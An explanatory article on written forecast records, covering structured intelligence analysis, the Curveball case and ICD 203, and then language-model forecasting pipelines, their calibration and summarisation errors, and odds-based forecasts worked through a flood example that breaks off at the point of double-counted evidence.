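# Automatically generated forecast records: setting out assumptions, evidence and reasoning for outside critique before a decision

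## Forecasts, decisions and the written record between them

A forecast record is a document that states a forecast and the hypotheses, assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind it. US intelligence analysts have had a formal duty to write something similar since 2007, and forecasters in other fields often attach a rationale (a written justification, usually in prose) to their numbers. Unlike a plain rationale, a forecast record keeps its parts separate, so a reader can dispute one without rejecting the whole. Software built on language models (AI systems trained on text to read and write prose) can now produce the forecast and the record together.

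The record is most useful to an outside reviewer who had no part in making the forecast and examines it before anyone acts on it. The timing matters partly because many actions are irreversible. A city that empties a reservoir because forecasters expect a flood cannot put the water back if the rain fails. It also matters because people who know how an event turned out tend to judge the reasoning by the result, crediting lucky guesses and faulting careful forecasts that missed. An event with an 80 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad reasoning. This problem is familiar in intelligence work, and Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) has a chapter on hindsight biases in the evaluation of intelligence reporting.

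### The parts of a record and its readers

Suppose a couple expect guests on Saturday and want to know whether their builder will have finished the bathroom by then. A hypothesis is one of the possible answers or explanations under consideration, such as that the work will run into next week. Evidence is information that someone else can check, such as that one wall still has no tiles. An assumption is something treated as true in the forecast without stated evidence, such as that the builder will turn up on both Thursday and Friday. An inference is a step from these to a conclusion. For example, tiling the wall takes a day and grouting another, so two working days are just enough.

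Much of a reviewer's work is telling evidence from assumption. The state of the wall is evidence, since anyone can look at it, but the builder's availability is an assumption, since nobody has asked about his other jobs. Writing that assumption down lets a friend notice the gap and suggest calling him, which the friend couldn't do after hearing only that the bathroom will probably be ready.

Readers of a forecast record need different things from it. The decision-maker needs the answer, how uncertain it is, and how likely the other outcomes are, because contingency plans depend on them. The outside reviewer needs to know where each piece of evidence came from, how much of the conclusion depends on it, and which alternatives the forecaster rejected and why. An auditor who checks the record after the outcome needs a dated, unaltered copy with a forecast precise enough to score. A one-page summary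 may be enough for the decision-maker but give the reviewer nothing to test.

### Probability, odds and the Brier score

A probability p runs from 0 (the event will not happen) to 1 (it certainly will). Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not, or p divided by 1 minus p. If the couple put the chance of a finished bathroom at 0.75, then:

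odds = 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 3, or three to one.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the single bathroom forecast:

score = (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the room is ready, and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it is not.

Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster should score below roughly that on evenly balanced questions. The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster chose the probability. Someone who got 0.75 by drawing a card scores the same as someone who got it by inspecting the wall, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by reading the record.

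### What the reviewers of the Curveball reports lacked

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence", in a joint estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. This was a judgement about the present, but its readers, like those of a forecast, had to decide whether the support was strong enough to act on. A central part of that support was the claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile plants, and nearly all the reporting behind that claim came from one Iraqi exile, codenamed Curveball.

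The National Security Archive's *The Record on Curveball* (2007) draws on declassified documents and former officials' accounts to describe how Curveball's story reached US intelligence. He arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. The German foreign intelligence service interviewed him and shared its reporting with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed translations to the CIA. Only one American official met him before the invasion of Iraq, and that official was not sure Curveball was who he said he was.

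On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell took the claim to the UN Security Council. According to the United Nations, he said the United States had first-hand descriptions of at least seven mobile factories. *Powell at U.N.*, an account from the US military's media service DVIDS, reports that he also cited a defector, a chemical engineer who described a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians. Travel records later confirmed that Curveball was not in Iraq at the time of the accident he had described. Post-war investigators found no evidence of mobile production plants, and in 2004 the CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting as fabricated.

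From 29 January, Powell and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters checking the speech item by item with the agency's specialists. Few outside reviewers will have better access. But the October estimate attributed its judgement on mobile plants to multiple sources, when Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people one each. The DIA had already declared one of those three a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report, and nobody told Powell. The estimate's drafters also described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. The DIA unit that circulated his reports had not tried to vet him, because it regarded that as the analysts' job.

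Some people inside the CIA had doubts, but how far up those doubts went is still disputed. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations, said he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in January 2003 and the director, George Tenet, on the night before the speech. Both men denied it. The National Security Archive finds their statements "difficult to reconcile with the other evidence". A written note on the source, attached to the estimate, would have reached Powell regardless of whose account is correct. Nobody can know whether it would have changed the speech, let alone the decision to invade, but Powell would at least have seen how limited the evidence was.

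### What ICD 203 requires

According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that US intelligence agencies evaluate the quality of their analytic writing. A 2007 directive turned that requirement into written standards. Its successor is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Four of its nine "tradecraft standards" correspond closely to the parts of a forecast record.

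Analysts should identify the sources behind each judgement and describe what affects their quality, including each source's access, motivation and possible bias, and whether anyone has validated it. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most to the key judgements, and a summary for the mobile plants would have had to identify one man as the main source.

Analysts express uncertainty using a fixed vocabulary in which each term has a numerical range. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, for instance, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Analysts must separate likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the strength of the basis for the judgement, and may not combine the two in one sentence. The vocabulary allows only a coarse check of accuracy later, because a Brier score is calculated from a single number and "likely" spans 25 percentage points.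 The National Intelligence University reports that the directive left confidence levels undefined and that analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently.

ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should distinguish them from the underlying information and state them explicitly when an argument depends on them or when they fill an important gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgement if the assumptions prove wrong. Analysts should identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially where uncertainty is high or where an unlikely event would have large effects, and name indicators that would make each alternative more or less likely.

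Under the directive, agencies also grade their own products against these standards, which leaves open how consistently two raters would apply them to the same text.

### Checking assumptions and comparing hypotheses

Requiring analysts to state their assumptions helps little if they do not notice them. The key assumptions check is a routine for finding them. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, describes a version in which a group first writes down its current conclusion where everyone can see it. The group then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and challenges them one at a time. Such a list might have caught an assumption that Drumheller recalls making. When he first heard that Curveball might be a fabricator, he thought it mattered little because he assumed that the agencies had other reporting on the mobile plants.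 The DIA unit assumed that someone else was responsible for checking the source.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) deals with a different weakness, the habit of picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. Heuer devised the method and set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds, and then the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions. The analyst puts these into a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.

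An item of evidence that fits every hypothesis has no diagnostic value. Heuer compares it to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but can infer little about which illness it is. The analyst moves such items to a separate list and then reads down the columns, looking for hypotheses to reject. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies ranks first, because it is easy to compile a long list of facts that agree with any reasonable idea. Finally, the analyst tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and names in advance the events that would change the judgement.

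A small matrix for the Curveball reports, using facts that US analysts had before the war, might look like this:

| Evidence | Plants existed and he worked on them | Plants existed but he knew of them by hearsay | He invented the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| His reports described a workable design in technical detail | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Satellite images showed a wall across the route he gave for the trailers | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
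| Years of UN inspections had found no mobile plant | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The top row was one of the main reasons the CIA's weapons analysts believed him, but it doesn't separate the hypotheses, because a man with some engineering knowledge could describe a plant he had never seen. The other two rows count against his story. However, the rows were chosen with hindsight. Another asylum seeker had reported transportable facilities in 2001 and did not retract the claim until October 2003, so a matrix made in 2002 should also have had a row that counted against invention.

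The analysts would also have filled in some cells differently. They suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites, and a CIA memorandum took the failed searches as a sign that the plants were well hidden. Their argument was respectable, since Heuer advises analysts not to rule out deception until they can disprove it. But if the searches would have failed whether the plants were hidden or absent, their failure favours neither explanation. A reviewer looking at the matrix could have pointed to that cell and asked for the reasoning behind it. Heuer similarly claims that the method leaves an audit trail and lets people who disagree find exactly where they differ, though he does not promise that it will produce a correct answer.

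Evidence that these routines improve judgement is thin. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found only a few relevant tests, with mixed results. In one pair of experiments, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in the first but had little effect in the second. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing view) only among participants without a professional intelligence background. RAND's own small sample of intelligence publications was somewhat more encouraging, because those using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. Broader coverage is useful to a reviewer, but it does not show that the judgements were right more often.

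### The cost of writing records, and the case for automation

Artner and colleagues heard complaints about time in almost all their unclassified interviews. Many analysts consider structured techniques too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines. Advocates reply that using the techniques early saves effort later in editing and in coordination between offices. Even so, ACH with five hypotheses and twenty items of evidence requires a hundred separate judgements before drafting begins, and the analyst has to revisit them when the evidence changes. Heuer noted that many analysts were also deterred because they thought discussing rejected alternatives made a report longer and less persuasive.

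Software could take over much of this labour. It might assist a human author, which is the aim of REASON, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes a plan to build tools that comment on an analyst's draft without writing it. More ambitiously, software could make the forecast and explain it too. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes finding good forecasts today as "slow and effortful". It outlines a hypothetical tool that anyone could query like a search engine and that would answer at the level of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accuracy.

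In the sketch, a user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and the tool turns it into several precise questions that events can settle. For each one, a model tuned for forecasting looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for other relevant information and produces a probability. The user then gets a summary, including how the precise questions may differ from what they had in mind. The tool might also warn users about subjects where its track record is weak, and show which disagreements make forecasts differ. A companion proposal for analysing news would set out competing explanations of an event with the evidence for each, which is close to automated ACH.

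This is a design, not a test of a working product. Forethought thinks a basic version is already within reach and rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. But it notes that language models are inconsistently calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities do not reliably match how often events occur, and that they often fail to identify questions their training did not prepare them for. Some of the most important questions are of this kind, with few past cases to go by. Forethought warns that people who trust such tools too much will make badly calibrated decisions, and it proposes tracking and publishing where the systems perform well and poorly.

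A published track record would help a decision-maker choose how much weight to give a numerical forecast, but it would be less useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Events eventually show how good the forecast was, but they provide no comparable score for the explanation. Forethought treats the quality of explanations as a separate challenge from the quality of predictions. It also separately lists a tool that puts numbers on questions and a system that explains forecasts to users among the components developers might build.

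## How software turns a question into a forecast record

Forecasting software usually works in stages. It defines the question, searches for information, extracts evidence, weighs the possible answers, drafts several forecasts, combines them into one number and shortens the reasoning to a readable length. A mistake at one stage carries into later ones, so a reviewer needs to know what information each stage receives and what it can lose.

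*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline of this kind, built around GPT-4. On 914 test questions, the pipeline's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the websites that posed the questions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, replaced the fixed sequence of searches with agents, language models that choose their own next action. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.1076 on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions on which the median of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the figures come from the system's own developers. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out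 if an event happens, the system scored 0.1258, against 0.1106 for the market prices.

An invented case shows what the stages have to produce. A relief agency keeps tents and water filters in a depot a day's drive from a riverside town. A storm may arrive at the weekend, and the agency has until noon on Friday to decide whether to send the supplies. If it waits, the road may flood before the trucks get through. If it sends them and the river stays low, the depot will have nothing left for any other district that needs help. On Wednesday the agency asks its software whether the town will flood.

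### Fixing the question

"Will the town flood?" is too loose to score, because people could argue afterwards about whether a few wet cellars count. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that a usable question about an event must specify the event, the rule for deciding whether it happened, the date on which that rule applies and the form of the answer. They also fix a decision time, and the forecast may use only information available before it. One question collected by Halawi and colleagues asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The answer counted as yes only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April.

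The agency's software turns the loose request into a similar question: "Will the gauge at the town bridge read 6.0 metres or more at any time from the start of Saturday to the end of Monday, according to the national water service's hourly readings?" The embankment is six metres high.

Some vagueness can survive this step. Alur and colleagues quote a ForecastBench question about whether a disaster will be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack, and two fair judges could disagree about "widely". A precise question can also miss what the decision depends on. If the river stays under six metres but blocked drains flood the town's streets, a forecast of "no" would still score well. The question may contain outdated numbers too. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, notes that some ForecastBench questions are about whether a figure will rise above its level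 on the forecast date, but give the level from the day someone wrote the question.

The AIA Forecaster accepts only yes-or-no questions about single events. An agency that also wanted to know how deep the water would be, or what day it would arrive, would have to ask about each separately.

### Searching, and dating what turns up

To search for articles, the pipeline that Halawi and colleagues built wrote some queries directly from the question and others from sub-questions, so a question about an election also led to searches on campaign finance and the economy. A cheaper model then rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discarded those with low ratings and summarised the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries went to the forecasting model. The team found the filter accurate and much cheaper than reading every article in full, but it could still discard an article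 whose decisive fact came in the last paragraph.

Each agent in the AIA Forecaster reads the results of one search before choosing the next. The agents work separately, so they may find quite different evidence. On ForecastBench, this kind of search lowered the Brier score from 0.1230 without search to 0.1140 with the better of two search services. Using the weaker service with a fixed list of queries lowered it only to 0.1217. Search mattered far more for current events. On 64 live prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

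The software then has to extract a list of facts from the articles, each with a source and a date. Dates are hard to get right. Alur and colleagues asked one search service for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and got a price from July 2025, because the web page had a live price display. Such a page can't reveal the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, but its publication date can make the evidence look older than it is, and a reviewer who opens the link later may find different text. If the software stores the retrieved text and the time of retrieval, the reviewer can check what the forecast used.

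In tests on past events, the same fault can make a system look skilled when it has only found the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 per cent of their search results contained information from after the cutoff date, and removing every suspect result barely changed their score. With a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, these leaks affected 57 per cent of the questions in one test set, and they dismissed its apparently excellent result. Murphy used a second language model to screen out leaks, and it caught 320 of 341. It also discarded 577 harmless results, so a system tested this way has less evidence than it would have in real use.

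### Keeping a running account

An agent that runs many searches builds up a long transcript, which is hard for a reviewer to check and may degrade the model's reasoning. Murphy tested an alternative called a structured belief state, a short form that the model rewrites at each step. The form gives a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The instructions tell the model to cite the search result behind each piece of evidence and to write a reason for each change in the probability. They also tell it to keep earlier evidence when it adds new evidence, because it could otherwise drop evidence that doesn't fit its forecast each time it rewrites the form.

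One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one run, the model started at a probability of 0.50 and cut it to 0.05 when a first search suggested that renaming attempts usually fail. It raised the probability to 0.65 after finding the president's order and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. After several inconclusive searches, it ended at 0.28, on the grounds that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images and that such sites take one to three years to update. The name did not appear before the deadline.

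That final drop came without any new search result. The model had already found signs that the site's maps were fixed images, but entered them as evidence against only at the end. A reviewer who has the whole sequence can see which entry changed the forecast and ask where the figure of one to three years came from. The final paragraph alone would not show that the forecast was 0.65 until the last step.

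The form can also be out of date when a run ends. In most of Murphy's experiments, a run that reached its ten-step limit without submitting an answer returned the probability from its latest form, which did not yet reflect the last search result. A record made from such a run could list evidence that had no effect on the probability.

The form's effect on accuracy depended on the model. Murphy measured it with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 0.5 scores 50. On 400 questions, the form added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. Murphy does not know why the models differed. In a smaller test, the model saw only its latest form and the newest search result, and did about as well as with the full transcript. Even when the form leaves accuracy unchanged,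 it helps reviewers by giving them much less to check.

### Rival hypotheses and hidden assumptions

The next stage should use the evidence to produce a list of possible answers and the arguments for each. Halawi and colleagues told their model to give reasons why the event might and might not happen, weigh them by importance, and then check the result for overconfidence and against the base rate (how often comparable events have happened). This is simpler than the matrix in Heuer's method, but it has a weakness, because "yes" and "no" can each cover several scenarios. The river might stay under six metres because the storm misses the valley, or because the storm hits but doesn't raise the river that far. Different evidence bears on each scenario, and a list of pros and cons mixes that evidence together.

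The agency's software starts with three hypotheses: the storm crosses the upper valley and the river reaches six metres; the storm crosses the upper valley but the river stays below that level; or the storm passes to the north and the river stays below that level.

The software needs a separate step for identifying assumptions, because Murphy's form has no field for them and neither Halawi and colleagues nor Alur and colleagues list a stage for this. It could adapt the key assumptions check by asking the model what must be true for the forecast to hold, then telling it to suppose each answer is false, one at a time, and forecast again from the same evidence. The software would keep only the assumptions that change the probability when reversed.

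The couple put the chance of a finished bathroom at 0.75. If they suppose the builder misses one of his two days, the chance might fall to 0.1, so the assumption that he will come on both days belongs in the record. If they suppose the guests dislike the tiles, the chance stays at 0.75, so the record can leave out the assumption that the guests will like them.

The size of the move shows how much the forecast depends on an assumption, but not how likely the assumption is to fail. If the couple think there is one chance in ten that the builder will miss a day, their forecast should be:

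0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.685

By taking his attendance for granted, they had overstated their chances by between six and seven percentage points.

Language models make this test harder because their forecasts vary from run to run. Murphy's five runs on the WorldAtlas question had a standard deviation of 0.20, so a shift of 0.1 between two single runs could easily be noise. The software would have to compare the average of several runs with the assumption to the average of several without it. It would also miss pairs of assumptions where either one is enough to support the forecast, since negating just one changes little. It can only negate assumptions the model listed, which is one reason to show the list to an outsider. None of the three teams tested a step like this, so their results don't show how often it would find the assumptions that matter.

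The model's first answers for the flood include three assumptions: the gates of a dam upstream will stay shut, the river channel is still clear after work in the spring, and the road to the town will stay open until Saturday. Negating the first sharply raises the chance of a flood and reveals a fourth hypothesis missing from the original list, in which the storm misses the valley but water from the dam still raises the river. Negating the assumption about the road leaves the forecast unchanged, because the river does not depend on the road. But the agency's decision does depend on it, so the software moves that assumption to a separate note for the decision-maker.

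### Ten forecasts and one published number

The software now drafts the forecast several times. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable because an agent might miss a key fact, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, or produce an outlier. They settled on ten forecasts per question, and averaging them lowered the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In separate tests on market questions, the first five forecasts provided most of the benefit. Halawi and colleagues had combined six forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

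Alur and colleagues tried having another model read all the forecasts and write an improved one, but this scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average of the forecasts, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervisor agent has the narrower job of finding points on which the agents' reasoning conflicts, such as two different base rates, and running its own searches to settle them. It then writes an updated forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system replaces the average with this update only if that confidence is high.

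The supervisor scored 0.1125, slightly better than averaging. Murphy found a similar method worse than a simple average in preliminary tests, but he gives no figures, and his supervisor did not see the agents' probabilities. It is therefore uncertain whether a supervisor improves accuracy. Either way, the supervisor's list of disagreements would help a reviewer see which claims are most worth checking.

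The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to hedge towards 0.5, perhaps because of how developers train them to please human raters, so an event that deserves 0.85 may get 0.6. The AIA Forecaster corrects for this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number, here the square root of 3. If p is the combined forecast and q the published one, then:

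log(q / (1 − q)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

This is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.73. A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 2.33, which become 4.34, so the published forecast is 0.81. A forecast of 0.5 does not change, and one below 0.5 moves down. If the agents are on the wrong side of 0.5, the correction makes their error worse.

On ForecastBench, the correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's, even though it uses no information about the event being forecast. It may not transfer to other systems, since Murphy found no clear overall benefit from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

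As a result, the record contains a number that no agent argued for. Suppose ten agents give forecasts between 0.5 and 0.9 that average 0.70, and the supervisor has only medium confidence in its update. The system publishes 0.81. If the software then attaches the best-written rationale, the reader may get an argument for 0.9. A summary of the majority view can leave out an important consideration. In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs averaged 0.57, but only the run that ended at 0.28 had noticed the fixed maps, which turned out to matter most.

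A usable record of such a forecast has to include each agent's number and reasons, the disagreements the supervisor found, the searches it ran, its update and confidence, the scaling factor, and whether the system used the average or the update. A reviewer can then trace the effect of an objection. If a bad source had pushed one agent to 0.9 and correcting it brings that agent down to 0.4, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and the published forecast from 0.81 to about 0.75. This example assumes that the agent's stated reasons are the ones that produced its number, but Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent written trace does not guarantee faithful reasoning.

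### What condensing takes out

Ten rationales and a supervisor's notes are too long for someone who has to decide within days, so the software summarises them. Because many systems have already summarised the source articles by this point, a claim may be summarised two or three times before anyone reads it.

Language models tend to broaden claims when they summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about particular patients into claims about patients in general, put past results in the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations. In one original text, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people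 with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. In the summary, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Experts had also summarized 100 medical articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Results differed widely between models. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 had the highest rates, while summaries from the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

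Models can also drop a source's qualifications. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise or rewrite 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia" and "cannot exclude". Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the uncertain statements into definite ones. The researchers had labelled the phrases automatically, and a human check found 82 per cent of a sample correct. Labelling mistakes may therefore account for some of the apparent errors, but they alone would not explain why the changes leaned so consistently towards certainty.

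Informal expressions of doubt may be especially easy to lose when text is shortened. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of medical videos on Japanese YouTube, found that shortened transcripts lost conversational hedges in particular, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. The study did not look at forecasting, but its finding suggests that a local official's "I think so, maybe" is more likely to be lost than an agency's "likely".

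In the flood case, the dam operator states in its notice that no release of water is planned, but that one cannot be ruled out if more water flows in. A summary that keeps only the first half turns a warning into reassurance and makes the assumption about the gates look like a fact. A summary that covers only the points supporting the final number can also omit contrary evidence entirely.

Telling the model to be careful does not reliably help. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty also failed to prevent the distortions that Du and colleagues measured. But lowering the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

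A reviewer can also compare the summary with its source afterwards. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this purpose, including whether a summary leaves out words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. The reviewer can answer them only if the record links each claim to the original text.

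A forecast can stay accurate even when the evidence behind it is compressed. In a side experiment on 80 questions, Murphy had software judge how well each batch of search results fitted a yes or a no. Cutting the batches from about 7,600 characters to 800 left accuracy almost unchanged. Good forecast scores are therefore not evidence that the summaries in a record are reliable.

### The agency's record

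By Wednesday afternoon the software has produced the following record, with the probability still blank.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to send the depot's supplies to the town, by noon on Friday |
| Question | Will the bridge gauge read 6.0 metres or more at any time from the start of Saturday to the end of Monday? |
| Resolution | The national water service's hourly readings |
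| Information cutoff | Noon on Wednesday |
| Hypotheses | 1. The storm crosses the upper valley and the river reaches six metres. 2. The storm crosses the valley but the river stays lower. 3. The storm passes to the north and the river stays lower. 4. The storm passes to the north but water from the dam takes the river to six metres (set aside while the first assumption holds). |
| Evidence for a flood | Water service, Wednesday 6 am: the gauge reads 4.2 metres, up 0.3 in a day. Weather service, Wednesday 9 am: heavy rain is likely over the upper valley from Friday evening. Dam operator, Monday: the reservoir is almost full; no release is planned, but one cannot be excluded if more water flows in. |
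| Evidence against | Weather service, same bulletin: the storm may still pass to the north. Regional newspaper, Tuesday: crews cleared the river channel below the town in the spring. |
| Assumptions | 1. The dam's gates stay shut until the end of Monday. 2. The channel is still clear. |
| Open questions | How high did the river rise after earlier storms of this size? The water service's archive should show this. |
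| What would change the forecast | A new storm track in Thursday's bulletin, or an announcement from the dam operator |
| Note for the decision-maker | The road to the town floods when the gauge passes five metres, so the trucks could be cut off before the town floods. |

A reviewer who sees this on Wednesday has two days to test it. The assumption about the gates is based on a notice from Monday that allows for a release, and nobody has called the dam operator to ask what inflow would make them open the gates. The assumption about the channel is based on one newspaper report of work done months ago. A local engineer could check that report by looking at the river.

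## Records that calculate the forecast from odds

The agency's record still has no probability in it. A language model could read the entries and write down a figure that seems to fit them, but a reviewer could not tell how much each entry counted. Alternatively, the model can assign a number to each piece of evidence, and the final probability is then calculated from those numbers. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditForecast, a system that uses this second method.

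### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

A single agent does all the work, using web search and code. Its instructions divide the forecast into a base probability, estimated before considering any case-specific evidence, and factors, which are current developments that the base probability leaves out.

After a brief search for background, the agent decides whether a standard numerical model suits the question. If one does, the agent commits to it and lists the inputs it needs before searching for them. In one example, the question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent chose a model in which the price has no trend and its daily percentage changes roughly follow a bell curve. Its only inputs are the current price ($296.71), the threshold, and the typical size of a day's move (1.53 per cent). The price had to rise by 1.1 per cent, or 0.72 of a typical move,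 which has a probability of 0.236 under the model.

The agent then looks for factors, searches for evidence on each, and applies two checks. For the scope check, it determines whether the numerical model already accounts for the factor. Apple's current price fails this check because it is one of the inputs. For the independence check, the agent determines whether two factors have the same underlying cause and merges them if they do.

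Each remaining factor gets an odds multiplier, above 1 if it favours yes and below 1 if it favours no. For Apple, the agent gave 0.85 to weak overnight trading in stock index futures, 0.78 to the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 to strong earnings and a share buyback. Multiplying the odds by all three lowered them from 0.308 to 0.229, a probability of 0.19. The shares did not close above $300. For each factor, the report gives the evidence, explains the effect, and gives the reason the base probability doesn't already account for it.

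### Where the formula comes from

The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event in light of some evidence. Write F for a flood and E for the evidence. Then:

P(F given E) = P(E given F) × P(F) / P(E)

P(no F given E) = P(E given no F) × P(no F) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is usually hard to estimate:

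P(F given E) / P(no F given E) = [P(F) / P(no F)] × [P(E given F) / P(E given no F)]

The left side is the odds of a flood after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the base odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a flood will happen than if it will not.

This much holds for any evidence, but E here stands for all of it together. Giving each item its own ratio requires a further assumption, conditional independence. It means that, for someone who already knew whether the town would flood, learning one item would not change how likely the others were. Under that assumption:

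final odds = base odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio n

probability = final odds / (1 + final odds)

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, which moves a forecast of 0.50 to 0.67 but a forecast of 0.95 only to 0.97. A forecast calculated this way always stays between 0 and 1, whereas adding a fixed number of percentage points for each factor could push it past 1.

### The flood forecast

The agency's record listed an open question about how high the river rose after earlier storms. Suppose the water service's archive records 40 occasions when forecasters warned of a storm this size, and the river reached six metres on eight of them. The base probability is 8/40 = 0.20, and the base odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

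Soil readings show that the ground is now saturated. According to the archive, it was also saturated before six of the eight floods and before 12 of the 32 storms that caused no flood, so:

ratio = (6/8) / (12/32) = 0.75 / 0.375 = 2.0

A direct count gives the same answer. The ground was saturated on 18 occasions. Six ended in a flood and 12 did not, so the odds of a flood were 0.5, twice the base odds.

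The archive has no such counts for the other two factors, so the agent estimates their ratios. The weather service expects heavy rain over the upper valley in particular, while many of the earlier warnings covered the whole region, so the agent uses a ratio of 1.5. The reservoir is almost full, but the agent assumes it can still hold back some water while the gates stay shut, and uses a ratio of 0.8.

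final odds = 0.25 × 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

probability = 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.375

| Factor | Ratio | Forecast without this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated ground | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| Rain forecast for the upper valley | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Spare reservoir capacity | 0.8 | 0.43 |

The last column follows *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar system that recalculates each forecast with one item of evidence left out. A reviewer with little time can see from this column that the saturated ground moves the forecast most. The column also makes the forecast contestable, meaning that someone can challenge one part and recalculate the result.

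### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the agent also finds a newspaper article that repeats the weather service's bulletin, and gives it a ratio of 1.5 as well. The odds rise to 0.90 and the probability to 0.47, although the article adds no new evidence about the weather.

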